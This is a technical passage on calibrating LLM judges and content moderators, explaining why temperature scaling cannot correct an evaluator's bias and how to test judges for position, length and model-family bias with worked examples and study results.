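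The ideal row may overstate what any head could achieve, because it depends on the target's probabilities, which are available only after the check. An equivalent row for confidence calibration would be even less informative. If we knew which answers were right, we could give those a temperature near zero and the others a very high one. Every right answer would then have a confidence near 100%, but we wouldn't know whether a head could predict which answers were right.

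The heads' failure on draft models only partly applies to chat models. A draft model is meant to match another model, and it can do so perfectly while both are wrong. The draft models were also underconfident, while chat models are mostly overconfident, and the heads were trained on a different objective from the one Xie and colleagues used. But the heads were trained on a full set of target probabilities at every position, which is much more information than one right or wrong label, and they still did no better than a single temperature. This result and the findings of Lamb and colleagues are a good reason to compare any token-level head with a single temperature fitted on the same data with the same loss.

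### Confidence without logits

Many commercial models return only text, so the easiest substitute for logits is to ask the model how confident it is. When Shen and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7b, the stated confidence was less well calibrated than the uncorrected token probabilities on MMLU and about the same on MRQA. Averaging over several requests reduced its ECE from 31.5% to 20.2% on MMLU but raised it from 13.0% to 17.1% on MRQA. Llama-2-7b is small and old, but GPT-4o's stated confidence as a judge, mentioned earlier, was no better calibrated.

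A developer with labelled examples can still calibrate a model's stated confidence by converting each stated probability into log-odds and fitting a temperature as usual. A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so it needs a cap, such as 99%. If almost every stated probability is 95%, the correction can do little more than replace 95% with the average accuracy, as in the worked fit.

The other option is to ask the same question several times and use the share of replies that agree, as Nakkiran and colleagues did. Ten replies take about ten times as much compute as one and still give a rough estimate. If a model gives an answer 70% of the time, that answer's share among ten replies has a standard error of 14 percentage points, which falls to about 6 with 50 replies. The share also depends on the sampling temperature, since near zero the replies will almost always agree, whether or not they are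 right.

### Linear probes for LLM judges

Logits can also be uninformative when they are available. Some LLM judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The reasoning has often settled the verdict by then, so the verdict token may have a probability near 100% even if the reasoning was doubtful. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, looked for a better signal in the judge's hidden states. Reading hidden states requires more access than reading logits, so this approach can't be used with a model that returns only text.

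Their linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations in one layer at the last token of the judge's output. They fitted the weights by minimising the Brier score, with right verdicts labelled 1 and wrong ones 0. Layers near the middle of the model worked best. The training examples came from about 23,000 pairs of responses in the Preference Proxy Evaluation (PPE) dataset, some labelled with a known correct response and others with a human preference. They also asked the judges to express any uncertainty before giving a verdict, so that the probe could use it.

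The probe was compared with stated confidence and with a majority vote over ten runs. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) for three of the eight judges. The probe's training data did not include JudgeBench or RewardBench.

| Judge | Test set | Stated | Majority vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | PPE, correctness | 13.1% | 20.2% | 2.5% |
| Llama 70B | JudgeBench | 14.5% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
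| Llama 70B | RewardBench | 4.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 32B | PPE, correctness | 10.8% | 13.7% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 32B | JudgeBench | 10.7% | 19.8% | 5.9% |
| Qwen 32B | RewardBench | 2.7% | 3.5% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | PPE, correctness | 15.2% | 10.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | JudgeBench | 12.7% | 10.0% | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | RewardBench | 1.9% | 2.8% | 19.2% |

The probe worked very well for the Llama and Qwen judges on PPE and fairly well on JudgeBench, with about a tenth of the computation the vote needed. With GPT-OSS, the vote had a lower ECE on both benchmarks, but the probe did better on the Kuiper statistic, a measure without bins that Radharapu and colleagues prefer.

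On RewardBench, the probe was the worst of the three methods for all three judges. Its confidence is too low because the questions are easier, so the judges are right more often than they were on the probe's training data. Radharapu and colleagues suggest that such caution is desirable where wrong verdicts have serious consequences. However, it also leads people to check more verdicts unnecessarily and, as with temperature scaling, detecting the problem requires labels from the new domain.

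Low ECE also doesn't mean that the probe can separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Radharapu and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. On JudgeBench, the probe reached 71% for Qwen 32B but only 58% for Llama 70B, the same as stated confidence. The verdict's token probability scored between 51% and 52% for both judges, and temperature scaling made almost no difference. For Llama 70B, the probe mainly brings the average confidence closer to the judge's actual accuracy, and would do little to help a developer who wants to send only the doubtful verdicts to people. The probe may also need retraining whenever the judge changes, because the information it uses may be in a different place in the hidden states.

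## Why a temperature does not remove an evaluator's bias

Temperature scaling changes a judge's confidence but not its verdicts, so it can correct overconfidence but not a bias towards acceptance. A judge that accepts three quarters of bad outputs will still accept them after scaling, however carefully a developer fits the temperature.

### Exaggeration and lean

Take a judge that accepts or rejects outputs, and write $z$ for its logit, the log-odds it gives to "valid". Write $s$ for the right logit, which the judge would report if its probabilities were correct. A simple model of the judge's errors is

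$$z = a s + b$$

The positive number $a$ scales the logits. If it is above 1, it moves every logit away from zero and makes the judge too confident in both directions. The number $b$ is the judge's bias, and a positive value shifts every logit towards "valid", including those of bad outputs.

Dividing by a temperature gives

$$\frac{z}{T} = \frac{a}{T}\, s + \frac{b}{T}$$

Setting $T = a$ removes the exaggeration and leaves $s + b/a$, so the judge's odds are still wrong by a factor of $e^{b/a}$. A higher temperature shrinks the bias further, but it shrinks $s$ by the same factor, which pushes the judge's probabilities toward 1/2.

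Here are the probabilities of "valid" for a judge with $a = 2$ and $b = 2$:

| Right logit $s$ | Right probability | Judge's probability | After $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% | 95% |
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 73% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 73% | 62% |
| −1 | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| −2 | 12% | 12% | 27% |

After temperature scaling, every probability in the table is too high. The one in the last row was correct before scaling because the evaluator's overconfidence and bias cancelled out, but scaling removed only the overconfidence.

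The judge gives an output a 50% chance of being valid when $s = -b/a$, but here the actual chance at that point is 27%. At any temperature, the judge accepts every output above that point, although the right cut-off is an actual chance of 50%.

Platt scaling can remove both errors because it has an intercept. It needs a multiplier of $1/a$ and an intercept of $-b/a$, here 0.5 and −1, the same values as for the comment filter in the section on fitting a temperature. The corrected judge rejects outputs with a 27% to 50% chance of being valid, which the uncorrected judge accepted.

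*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared temperature scaling with Platt scaling on scores pooled from many LLM judges. On RewardBench, the pooled score had an NLL of 0.229 with a fitted temperature and 0.022 with Platt scaling. Platt scaling with a positive multiplier can't reorder the scores, so an NLL as low as 0.022 means the pooled score already separated the two classes almost perfectly. Most of the error left after temperature scaling came from where the scores were centred, which a temperature can't change.

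When an evaluator's bias is small, temperature scaling may be enough. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a small model that checks answers against a reference answer. Its probabilities were already reasonably calibrated, and a temperature of 1.75 made the calibration nearly perfect. The calibration check compared the predicted probability of "correct" with the share of answers that were correct, so it would have revealed a large bias.

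The same two-part model applies to rating scales. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that judges' ratings often differ from people's by half a point or more on a 1-to-5 scale. One of its two methods fits an intercept and a slope for each judge and scoring guide, using 50 to 100 items that people have also rated.

A straight line is only an approximation. For instance, if a judge favours long answers, its bias varies with their length, and a single intercept would correct only the average bias.

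### Why no temperature can reverse a verdict

The next result doesn't depend on the straight line. Let $T(x)$ be any rule that gives each input a positive temperature, whether it is one number for all inputs or the output of a neural network. The probability of "valid" becomes

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z(x)/T(x)}}$$

Dividing $z(x)$ by a positive temperature $T(x)$ does not change its sign. If $z(x)$ is positive, the exponential is below 1 and $p(x)$ is above 50%. If $z(x)$ is negative, the exponential is above 1 and $p(x)$ is below 50%. A judge that accepts outputs above 50% therefore gives the same verdict at every positive temperature.

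When the verdict is wrong, the correct answer has a probability below 50%. Raising the temperature brings that probability closer to 50%, but no finite temperature raises it to 50%. A wrong verdict therefore always adds more than $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to the NLL.

TPR, TNR, accuracy and the reported pass rate are all calculated from the verdicts, which a temperature does not change. Even an ideal $T(x)$ that identified every wrong verdict could only lower the confidence of each one to near 50%. This would be useful because people could then check exactly those verdicts, but the judge would not have corrected them.

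The proof assumes a cut-off of 50%. Suppose a developer instead accepts only outputs with at least a 90% probability of being valid. With $T = 2$, an output passes only if its original odds were at least $9^2 = 81$ to 1, a probability of about 98.8%. This makes the judge stricter, and its TNR may well rise. But the developer could have made it equally strict by raising the cut-off on the original probabilities to 98.8%. Any change that a single temperature makes to the verdicts can also be made by moving the cut-off.

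### A worked example

A hypothetical judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, roughly the rates that Jain and colleagues measured, grades 4,000 outputs, of which 92.5% are valid. It assigns 99% confidence to every verdict.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid output | 3,552 | 148 | 3,700 |
| Invalid output | 225 | 75 | 300 |
| Total | 3,777 | 223 | 4,000 |

The judge is right on 3,627 outputs, or 90.7%, so it is overconfident by about eight points. The best temperature is

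$$T = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln (3627/373)} \approx 2.02$$

This lowers every confidence to 90.7% and brings the ECE to zero, so the judge is now perfectly calibrated by the usual measure. However, its "valid" verdicts are right 94.0% of the time (3,552 out of 3,777) and its "invalid" verdicts only 33.6% of the time (75 out of 223).

The error is easier to see in the probability of "valid" than in the confidence:

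| Outputs | Original probability of "valid" | With $T = 2.02$ | Share really valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 99% | 90.7% | 94.0% |
| Rejected | 1% | 9.3% | 66.4% |
| All | 93.5% | 86.1% | 92.5% |

Temperature scaling moved the average probability further from the true pass rate. Before scaling, the judge's probabilities were too high for accepted outputs and too low for rejected ones, and the two errors nearly cancelled out. After scaling, the probabilities are too low for both groups. A developer who estimated the pass rate by averaging the probabilities would be off by one point before scaling and by more than six points after it.

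Computing ECE from the probability of "valid" instead of the confidence reveals the problem. This ECE is 8.3% before temperature scaling and 6.4% after, so most of the error remains. Both versions are worth computing for a judge with two possible verdicts.

An adaptive temperature would do better if it could depend on the verdict. A temperature of 1.67 gives accepted outputs the correct probability of 94.0%. But rejected outputs need a probability of 66.4%, and no positive temperature can move the evaluator's probability across 50%. Many adaptive designs also couldn't set a different temperature for each verdict, because the margin between the two logits is the same for both.

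### Platt scaling on the same judge

Platt scaling fits two parameters and this judge has only two different logits, so the fit is exact. The corrected logit is $0.226z + 1.72$, which gives 94.0% for accepted outputs and 66.4% for rejected ones. The average is now 92.5%, which equals the true pass rate.

But both probabilities are above 50%, because bad outputs are so rare here that even an output the judge rejected is more likely to be good than bad. The corrected judge therefore accepts everything, which raises accuracy from 90.7% to 92.5% but lowers the TNR from 25% to zero. A developer who wants to catch bad outputs should not use the 50% cut-off, and could instead have a person check all outputs with a probability of 66.4%, which include a quarter of the bad ones.

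The positive intercept pushes the judge further towards acceptance even though it already accepts too many bad outputs. This can happen because the TNR is calculated from bad outputs alone, while $b$ also depends on how common bad outputs are. The judge rejects outputs that are probably valid, so measured by $b$ it leans towards rejection.

This dependence becomes a problem when the developer tests a new model. Suppose only 70% of the new model's outputs are valid, while the judge's TPR and TNR stay the same. The judge accepts 96% of the valid outputs and 75% of the invalid ones, or 89.7% of the total. Platt scaling still assigns 94.0% to accepted outputs and 66.4% to rejected ones, for an average of 91.2%. This estimate is 21 points too high, slightly worse than using the judge's 89.7% acceptance rate.

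The right probabilities for the new model are 74.9% and 27.2%. In log-odds, both are about 1.67 lower than the old ones, which is the difference between the log-odds of 92.5% and 70%. A new intercept would therefore be enough, but to calculate it the developer would need the new model's pass rate, which the test was meant to find. The developer can recover that rate, 70%, from the 89.7% and the judge's TPR and TNR.

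Platt scaling also needs enough labelled examples of the rarer verdict. A calibration set of 400 outputs would contain only about 22 rejections from this judge, so the 66.4% estimate for rejected outputs would have a standard error of about ten percentage points, compared with just over one point for accepted outputs.

### Content moderators that err in opposite directions

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators, which flag a text as unsafe or let it pass. This task has the same form as accepting or rejecting an output. Hu combined seven existing safety benchmarks into a set of about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful, and had six general-purpose models with 7 to 32 billion parameters judge every text. The models answered A to flag the text or B to let it pass, and Hu calculated their confidence from the logits of the two letters.

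For each model, Hu fitted one temperature on half of the texts and measured ECE on the other half, then repeated this with 20 random splits. In the table, false alarms are the share of harmless texts that a model flagged, and misses are the share of harmful texts that it let pass:

| Model | False alarms | Misses | Fitted $T$ | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% |
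| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% |

All six models were overconfident, and temperature scaling reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The false alarms and misses stayed the same, as the proof above shows they must. Llama still flagged about 85% of harmless texts, and OLMo still missed more than half of the harmful ones.

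OLMo also shows that a low ECE is no evidence against bias. Before any correction, it had the lowest ECE of the five models that Hu ranked, and the highest miss rate. (Hu left Qwen2.5-32B out of the ranking because of differences in how it was run.)

Hu also calculated the original ECE separately for harmful and harmless texts. Llama's was 3% on harmful texts and 73% on harmless ones, while OLMo's was 31% and 6%. Splitting the ECE shows the direction of the bias, which the overall ECE does not show.

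The benchmark's even split between harmful and harmless texts makes Llama look better than it would in use. On the benchmark, about 52% of its flags are right, and a high temperature can bring its confidence close to that. On a website where 5% of posts are harmful, the same error rates would mean that only about 5% of its flags are right, but no temperature could lower its confidence in a flag below 50%.

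Asking people to check the least confident verdicts didn't help much with OLMo either. When Hu removed the less confident half of its verdicts, the error rate on the rest was 24.7%, compared with 32.2% overall. For Gemma, the same step cut the error rate from 17.3% to 8.4%. A single temperature can't improve these results, because with two classes it keeps the verdicts in the same order of confidence.

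Changing the prompt or the model did change the direction of the errors. When Hu swapped the letters so that B meant "flag", Llama's false alarms on one benchmark fell from 97% to 33%. On a set of moral judgments, OLMo went from missing 80% of the immoral actions to missing 2%, but its false alarms rose from 3% to 73%. Some of the apparent bias towards flagging or passing was therefore a bias towards a letter or its place in the prompt. A version of Llama with additional training in reasoning had much more balanced errors, with 16.5% false alarms and 20.8% misses.

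### Rankings from pairwise comparisons

A judge that compares two answers can also be used to rank many. Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, studied judges that do this for news summaries. They give each summary $i$ a quality score $u_i$, chosen so that the score differences match the judge's probabilities as closely as possible:

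$$p_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the judge's probability that summary $i$ is better than summary $j$. This is a version of the Bradley–Terry model.

In this model, the difference between two scores is the logit of the judge's preference. Dividing the logits by $T$ therefore divides all score differences by $T$, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Fathullah and Gales conclude that temperature scaling can calibrate the comparisons without affecting the ranking.

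Their argument applies to one comparison at a time. It holds exactly if a single set of scores fits all the comparisons, but real judges are often inconsistent. Suppose a judge prefers B to A with 75% probability, A to C with 99% and B to C with 55%. When every pair has been compared, the model ranks the answers by their total probability of winning, so B comes first with 1.30 to A's 1.24. At $T = 2$, A comes first with 1.27 to B's 1.16. The judge still prefers the same answer in each pair, but A's near-certain win over C lost less probability than B's two narrower wins combined. The effect may be small in practice, and it has nothing to do with correcting a bias.

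Position bias shows the limits of a low ECE particularly well. Fathullah and Gales tested Flan-T5, a model with three billion parameters, on 100 articles with 16 summaries each. For coherence, these were the ECE values:

| Comparisons | No temperature | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|
| One order at a time | 9.8% | 1.0% |
| Average of both orders | 2.8% | 2.6% |

Averaging the two orders cancels position bias, and this alone removed most of the calibration error. But the lowest ECE came from fitting a temperature to the original comparisons, which still depended on the order of the summaries. Choosing the method with the lowest ECE would therefore keep the bias. Fathullah and Gales also appear to have fitted the temperatures on the same summaries they used to measure ECE, which would make the results in the right-hand column look better than they should.

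Their other remedy for position bias is a "home advantage", a constant added to the difference between the two scores, which plays the same role as $b$. They estimate it together with the scores from the judge's answers in both orders, so they need no human labels. A temperature would divide the home advantage and the score differences by the same number, so the advantage would remain just as large relative to the differences in quality.

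### When a temperature changes the score

A judge that grades on a scale is a partial exception. Suppose it scores texts from 0 to 9 and a developer reports the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge gives a text an 8 with 90% probability and a 3 with 10%, the average is 7.5. At $T = 2$, the probabilities become 75% and 25%, and the average falls to 6.75, although the most likely score is still 8.

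The temperature lowers deserved scores as well as inflated ones, so it does not correct a lenient judge's bias, even though it can appear to. Suppose a second text gets an 8 with 60% probability and a 3 with 40%, for an average of 6. At $T = 2$ its average is about 5.75, and the gap between the two texts shrinks from 1.5 points to 1. At very high temperatures, every text averages about 4.5, whatever its quality.

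Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether a higher temperature helps when a judge overuses certain numbers. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) describes this fault as a tendency to give certain scores whatever the input. Sato and colleagues had open models from four families, each with seven or eight billion parameters, rate translations and grammar corrections from 0 to 9, and averaged ten sampled scores for each text. They varied the sampling temperature from 0.4 to 1.3 rather than fitting a temperature to labels.

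The fine-tuned models' scores clustered heavily around 8, even where human scores varied widely. The base models' scores clustered much less. Sato and colleagues measured the clustering by kurtosis, which is high when most scores sit in a narrow peak and a few lie far from it. For English–German translations, human scores had a kurtosis of 1.5. The kurtosis of Gemma's scores rose from 0.3 before fine-tuning to 128 after, and their correlation with human scores fell from 0.33 to 0.08. The other three fine-tuned models correlated better with human scores than their base versions did on this task, despite the clustering.

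Higher temperatures reduced the clustering of scores, especially in the models that had the most, but did not reliably improve the ratings. Sampling more varied scores does not make the judge better at telling good translations from bad ones. The correlation with human scores was highest at the models' default temperatures, which are 1.0 for Gemma and 0.7 for the others.

Sato and colleagues also tried a correction aimed directly at the overused numbers. It gives each sampled score a weight equal to how often people give that score divided by how often the judge does. This is equivalent to adding a separate intercept to each score's logit. On the English–German translations, it reduced the clustering for all four models, but the correlation rose for only two of them:

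| Model | Kurtosis before | Kurtosis after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 128.2 | 47.9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Mistral | 52.9 | 3.4 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 | 21.1 | 11.9 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 2 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Qwen's increase was only 0.002. Changing the scale in the prompt worked best overall, though the best scale depended on the model and the task. With a scale from 1 to 100, Gemma's correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.14, which is still very weak. So removing a judge's bias toward certain numbers is not enough if its scores contain little information about quality.

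### Whether bias is a calibration problem

Researchers disagree about whether calibration methods can address bias. Jain and colleagues argue that these methods, including adaptive versions of temperature scaling, mainly address general overconfidence, and that a low true negative rate (TNR) is a separate fault. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) defines bias as a form of miscalibration.

It considers judges that choose between two answers. Write $f(X)$ for the judge's probability that the first answer is better, and let $Y$ be 1 if people prefer the first answer and 0 if they prefer the second. For a group of comparisons $g$, such as those in which one answer is longer, and a set of probability ranges $I$, the bias is

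$$\text{bias}_g(f) = \max_{I} \left| \mathbb{E}\left[\, Y - f(X) \mid X \in g,\ f(X) \in I \,\right] \right|$$

A judge's bias on a group of answers is the largest gap, within any range of predicted probabilities, between how often the judge expects people to prefer those answers and how often they do. If the judge gives longer answers an 80% chance of being better and people prefer them only 60% of the time, its bias in that range is 20 points. Keeping this bias small in every group amounts to multicalibration.

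Both positions agree that a single temperature does not remove bias. If we apply the same definition of bias to the judge in the worked example, with "valid" in place of "the first answer is better", its bias at $T = 2.02$ is 57 percentage points, because it gives rejected outputs a 9.3% probability of being valid when 66.4% of them are. We can detect this bias even if we treat all outputs as a single group. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* classes temperature scaling as a method that learns one global correction, and reports that its own group-wise method did better than such corrections in all 14 comparisons.

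A separate temperature for each group can remove some biases in this sense. Suppose a judge is 95% confident whenever it prefers an answer from its own model family, but is right only 70% of the time. A temperature of about 3.5 for those cases lowers its confidence to 70%, which removes the group's miscalibration, but the judge still picks the same answers. If it were right only 40% of the time, reversing the verdict would be better, and no positive temperature could do that.

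The real disagreement between the two measures of bias appears after Platt scaling. On the outputs used to fit it, the corrected judge has no bias by the group-wise definition when all outputs form one group, because its probabilities of 94.0% and 66.4% exactly match the shares of outputs that are valid. By Jain and colleagues' measure it is worse than before, because at a cut-off of 50% it no longer rejects anything and its TNR is zero. The results differ because the group-wise definition uses the share of valid outputs among those given a certain probability, while TPR and TNR measure how often the judge accepts valid outputs and rejects invalid ones.

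The better measure depends on the purpose. Calibrated probabilities are the right goal for deciding what to do with one output, because that decision depends on how likely the output is to be valid. Comparing models with different pass rates requires measures of the judge that don't change with the pass rate. TPR and TNR can meet this requirement, but only if the judge is about equally good at spotting each model's errors, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. If a new model makes subtler mistakes, the judge's TNR could fall, and both the old probabilities and the old error rates would then be wrong for that model.

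## Testing an LLM judge for bias

Five tests cover the biases described so far. They all compare groups of verdicts, because an overall average can hide a bias within one group.

| Test | What it needs | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| TPR and TNR | Outputs that people have labelled valid or invalid | One rate far below the other |
| Both orders | Pairs of answers, no human labels | Many reversals, mostly towards the same position |
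| Length | Pairs with a human preference | More errors when the shorter answer is better |
| Model family | Answers and judges from several families | More support for an answer from its own family's judge than from other judges |
| Confidence by group | The judge's confidence, and labels for each group | Confidence well above accuracy in some groups |

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises developers to select outputs for human labelling at random and to keep them separate from any data used to tune the judge. If a developer adjusts a prompt until the judge agrees with 100 labels, the judge will probably agree with those 100 more often than with new ones.

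### Valid and invalid outputs

For the first test, people label a sample of outputs, and the developer calculates the judge's TPR and TNR. Overall accuracy can even rank judges in the wrong order, as it does for these three on a task where 92.5% of outputs are valid:

| Judge | TPR | TNR | Overall accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 0 |
| Lenient | 96% | 25% | 90.7% | 0.21 |
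| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 90.0% | 0.80 |

The balanced judge is the only one that catches most of the bad outputs, yet it has the lowest accuracy. The last column shows J = TPR + TNR − 1, which measures how well a judge separates valid from invalid outputs. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts everything or decides at random.

Mistakes in the human labels can distort the TNR badly when invalid outputs are rare. If 75 of 1,000 outputs are invalid and annotators wrongly mark 2% of the valid ones as invalid, about 18 valid outputs are added to the 75. The balanced judge correctly accepts most of the 18, which lowers its measured TNR from 90% to about 74%. Having a second person check every output marked invalid is a precaution that takes fairly little work.

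### What the labels cost

The TNR is the expensive rate to measure, because only invalid outputs count towards it. With $m$ invalid outputs, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{TNR}\,(1-\text{TNR})}{m}}$$

The fraction under the root is the variance that Lee and colleagues use for the TNR. To know a TNR near 25% to within 10 percentage points, a developer needs

$$m = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}{0.10^2} \approx 72$$

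If 7.5% of outputs are invalid, finding 72 invalid ones takes about 72 / 0.075 = 960 random outputs. The other 888 are valid, which is enough to estimate a TPR of 96% to within about 1.3 points. Annotators for Jain and colleagues spent an estimated 200 hours on about 5,000 pieces of feedback. At that rate, 960 labels would take about 38 hours.

Estimating a TNR near 50% to the same 10-point margin takes 96 invalid outputs. This fits the estimate in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) that 100 items leave a rate uncertain by about 10 points. Halving the margin to five points takes four times as many labels, or 3,840 randomly sampled outputs for a TNR near 25%.

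*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* suggests at least 30 human labels per condition. That is far too few for this test, since 30 random outputs would include only two or three invalid ones.

### Oversampling invalid outputs

A developer may need fewer labels if the sample deliberately includes more invalid outputs than a random sample would contain. The TPR and TNR remain undistorted because each rate uses only valid or only invalid outputs. Overall accuracy and the pass rate depend on the mix of the two, so calculating them from the same sample requires reweighting it.

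The added invalid outputs must be typical of those the judge will evaluate. Planted errors, or outputs from a much weaker model, may be easier to spot and make the TNR look too high. Taking invalid outputs only from those the judge rejected is worse, because the measured TNR would then always be 100%.

Rejected outputs are still useful if the developer also samples the accepted ones and scales up both counts. Take the lenient judge's 4,000 verdicts from the previous section, and suppose people label 300 of the accepted outputs and 100 of the rejected ones:

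| Judge's verdict | Total | Labelled | Found invalid | Estimated invalid in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 3,777 | 300 | 18 | 227 |
| Rejected | 223 | 100 | 34 | 76 |

The estimated TNR is 76 / (76 + 227), or 25%. The margin of error is again about 10 points, but it takes 400 labels instead of 960. Kim (2026) develops a two-stage design of this kind in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. The judge rates everything and people rate a subsample, with more human ratings for the kinds of output where the judge's ratings are hard to predict.

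The best mix of valid and invalid outputs depends on what the developer wants to know. To estimate the pass rate precisely, Lee and colleagues label a pilot of about ten outputs of each kind, estimate both rates, and then decide how many more of each to label. By their variance formula, the best calibration set for the lenient judge would have about 15% invalid outputs, only twice the natural share. A developer who mainly wants to know how many invalid outputs the judge passes should include many more of them.

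### The same pair in both orders

The developer tests for position bias by showing the judge each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders. This doubles the number of verdicts but needs no human labels.

Some reversals are just noise. If the order of the answers doesn't affect a judge, and it picks answer A with probability $p$ each time, its two verdicts differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. A reversal rate above 50% therefore means that the order is affecting the verdicts.

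Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open models as judges in *Who Judges Matters*. The judges compared answers to 194 prompts and gave 9,312 verdicts. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs overall and 78.8% for Gemma. The judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time. If we ignore ties, these figures imply that when the winner changed, the judge had nearly always picked whichever answer came first.

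A judge can also be biased when its reversal rate is under 50%. This bias can be detected by comparing how often the judge picks whichever answer is shown first in both orders with how often it picks whichever is shown second. Noise should produce about equal numbers of each. If a judge reverses 20 pairs out of 100 and picks the first answer both times in 18 of those 20, it has a clear position bias despite its low reversal rate.

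Closed models have this problem too. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Qwen-Plus and GLM-4-Plus, and each changed its verdict after the swap in more than 45% of cases.

### Errors by length

A judge that usually picks the longer answer isn't necessarily biased, because longer answers may really be better. The test therefore needs human preferences, and it compares the judge's accuracy on pairs where people prefer the longer answer with its accuracy on the rest. Here is an invented result for 200 pairs:

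| People prefer | Pairs | Judge picks longer | Judge picks shorter | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 120 | 108 | 12 | 90% |
| Shorter answer | 80 | 32 | 48 | 60% |

The judge is right on 78% of all pairs, but it makes most of its errors when the shorter answer is better. The 30-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is much too large to be chance.

The next step is to split the pairs by how much their lengths differ. If length causes the errors, the gap should grow with the length difference and nearly vanish for answers of similar length. If the gap doesn't follow this pattern, the longer answers may have something else that the judge favors, such as more headings or citations. For a judge that accepts or rejects single outputs, the equivalent test is to calculate TPR and TNR separately for short and long outputs.

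Developers need to run this test on each judge they consider. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found length bias in three of its four judges but not in the fourth, Skywork. It warns that overall agreement with human preferences can hide such differences.

Agreement among several LLM judges doesn't rule out a length bias either, because they may all share it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had LLM judges and people rate how verbose some texts were. The judges' ratings correlated with length at 0.87, and the human ratings at 0.44. This shows that LLM judges can respond to length more strongly than people do, although the ratings were of verbosity, not quality.

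### Errors by model family

Awuni and colleagues also tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family. Each judge compared answers from all four families, but none judged its own answers.

We can test whether a judge favors its own family by comparing how much different judges support the same answers. For example, we can check whether the Qwen judge supports Qwen's answers more than the other three judges do. Checking whether a judge supports its own family more than the others doesn't work, because some families write better answers. If Qwen's answers are the best, a fair Qwen judge will support them most.

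We can write the share of comparisons that family $c$ wins with judge $j$ as

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here $b_c$ is the average strength of the family's answers, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support from this particular judge. With four families, the obvious test for family $f$ gives $\frac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$, which mixes quality with bias. Comparing judges gives $\frac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, and quality drops out. The results, with a reversed pair counting as half a win for each side, were:

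| Answers from | Wins with own family's judge | Wins with the other judges | Difference | Obvious test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62% | 54% | 8 points | 16 points |
| Llama | 54% | 51% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Gemma | 54% | 46% | 8 points | 6 points |
| Yi | 50% | 42% | 8 points | 0 points |

The obvious test makes Qwen look very biased and Yi look fair, although both judges gave their own model family about the same extra support. The test's results correlated at 0.95 with the strength of each family's answers.

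This method treats the other judges as the standard, and they could be wrong. Awuni and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on pairs where two people had agreed on a verdict, and accounting for the human verdict did not reduce the effect. The average difference of 6.7 points is large enough to change rankings, since the median gap between adjacent models in the top ten of one version of the AlpacaEval leaderboard was only 1.1 points.

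Judges may favour answers from their own model family partly because they find the text more predictable. On average, a judge gave each token in its own family's answers about twice the probability it gave tokens in other families' answers. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that predictability causes the preference.

### When a judge prefers its own answers

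Self-preference is harder to test because a judge's own answers may actually be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tests models on medical answers, addresses this by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank outside judges give that answer. Awuni and colleagues also compared judges on the same answer. Three other studies separate bias from quality in different ways, and they disagree about which models are biased.

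Chen, Wang and colleagues compared each judge with a panel of three other models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their DBG score is the share of wins that a judge gives its own answers minus the share that the panel gives them. They used 500 examples from each of three datasets, covering general instructions, translation and truthfulness.

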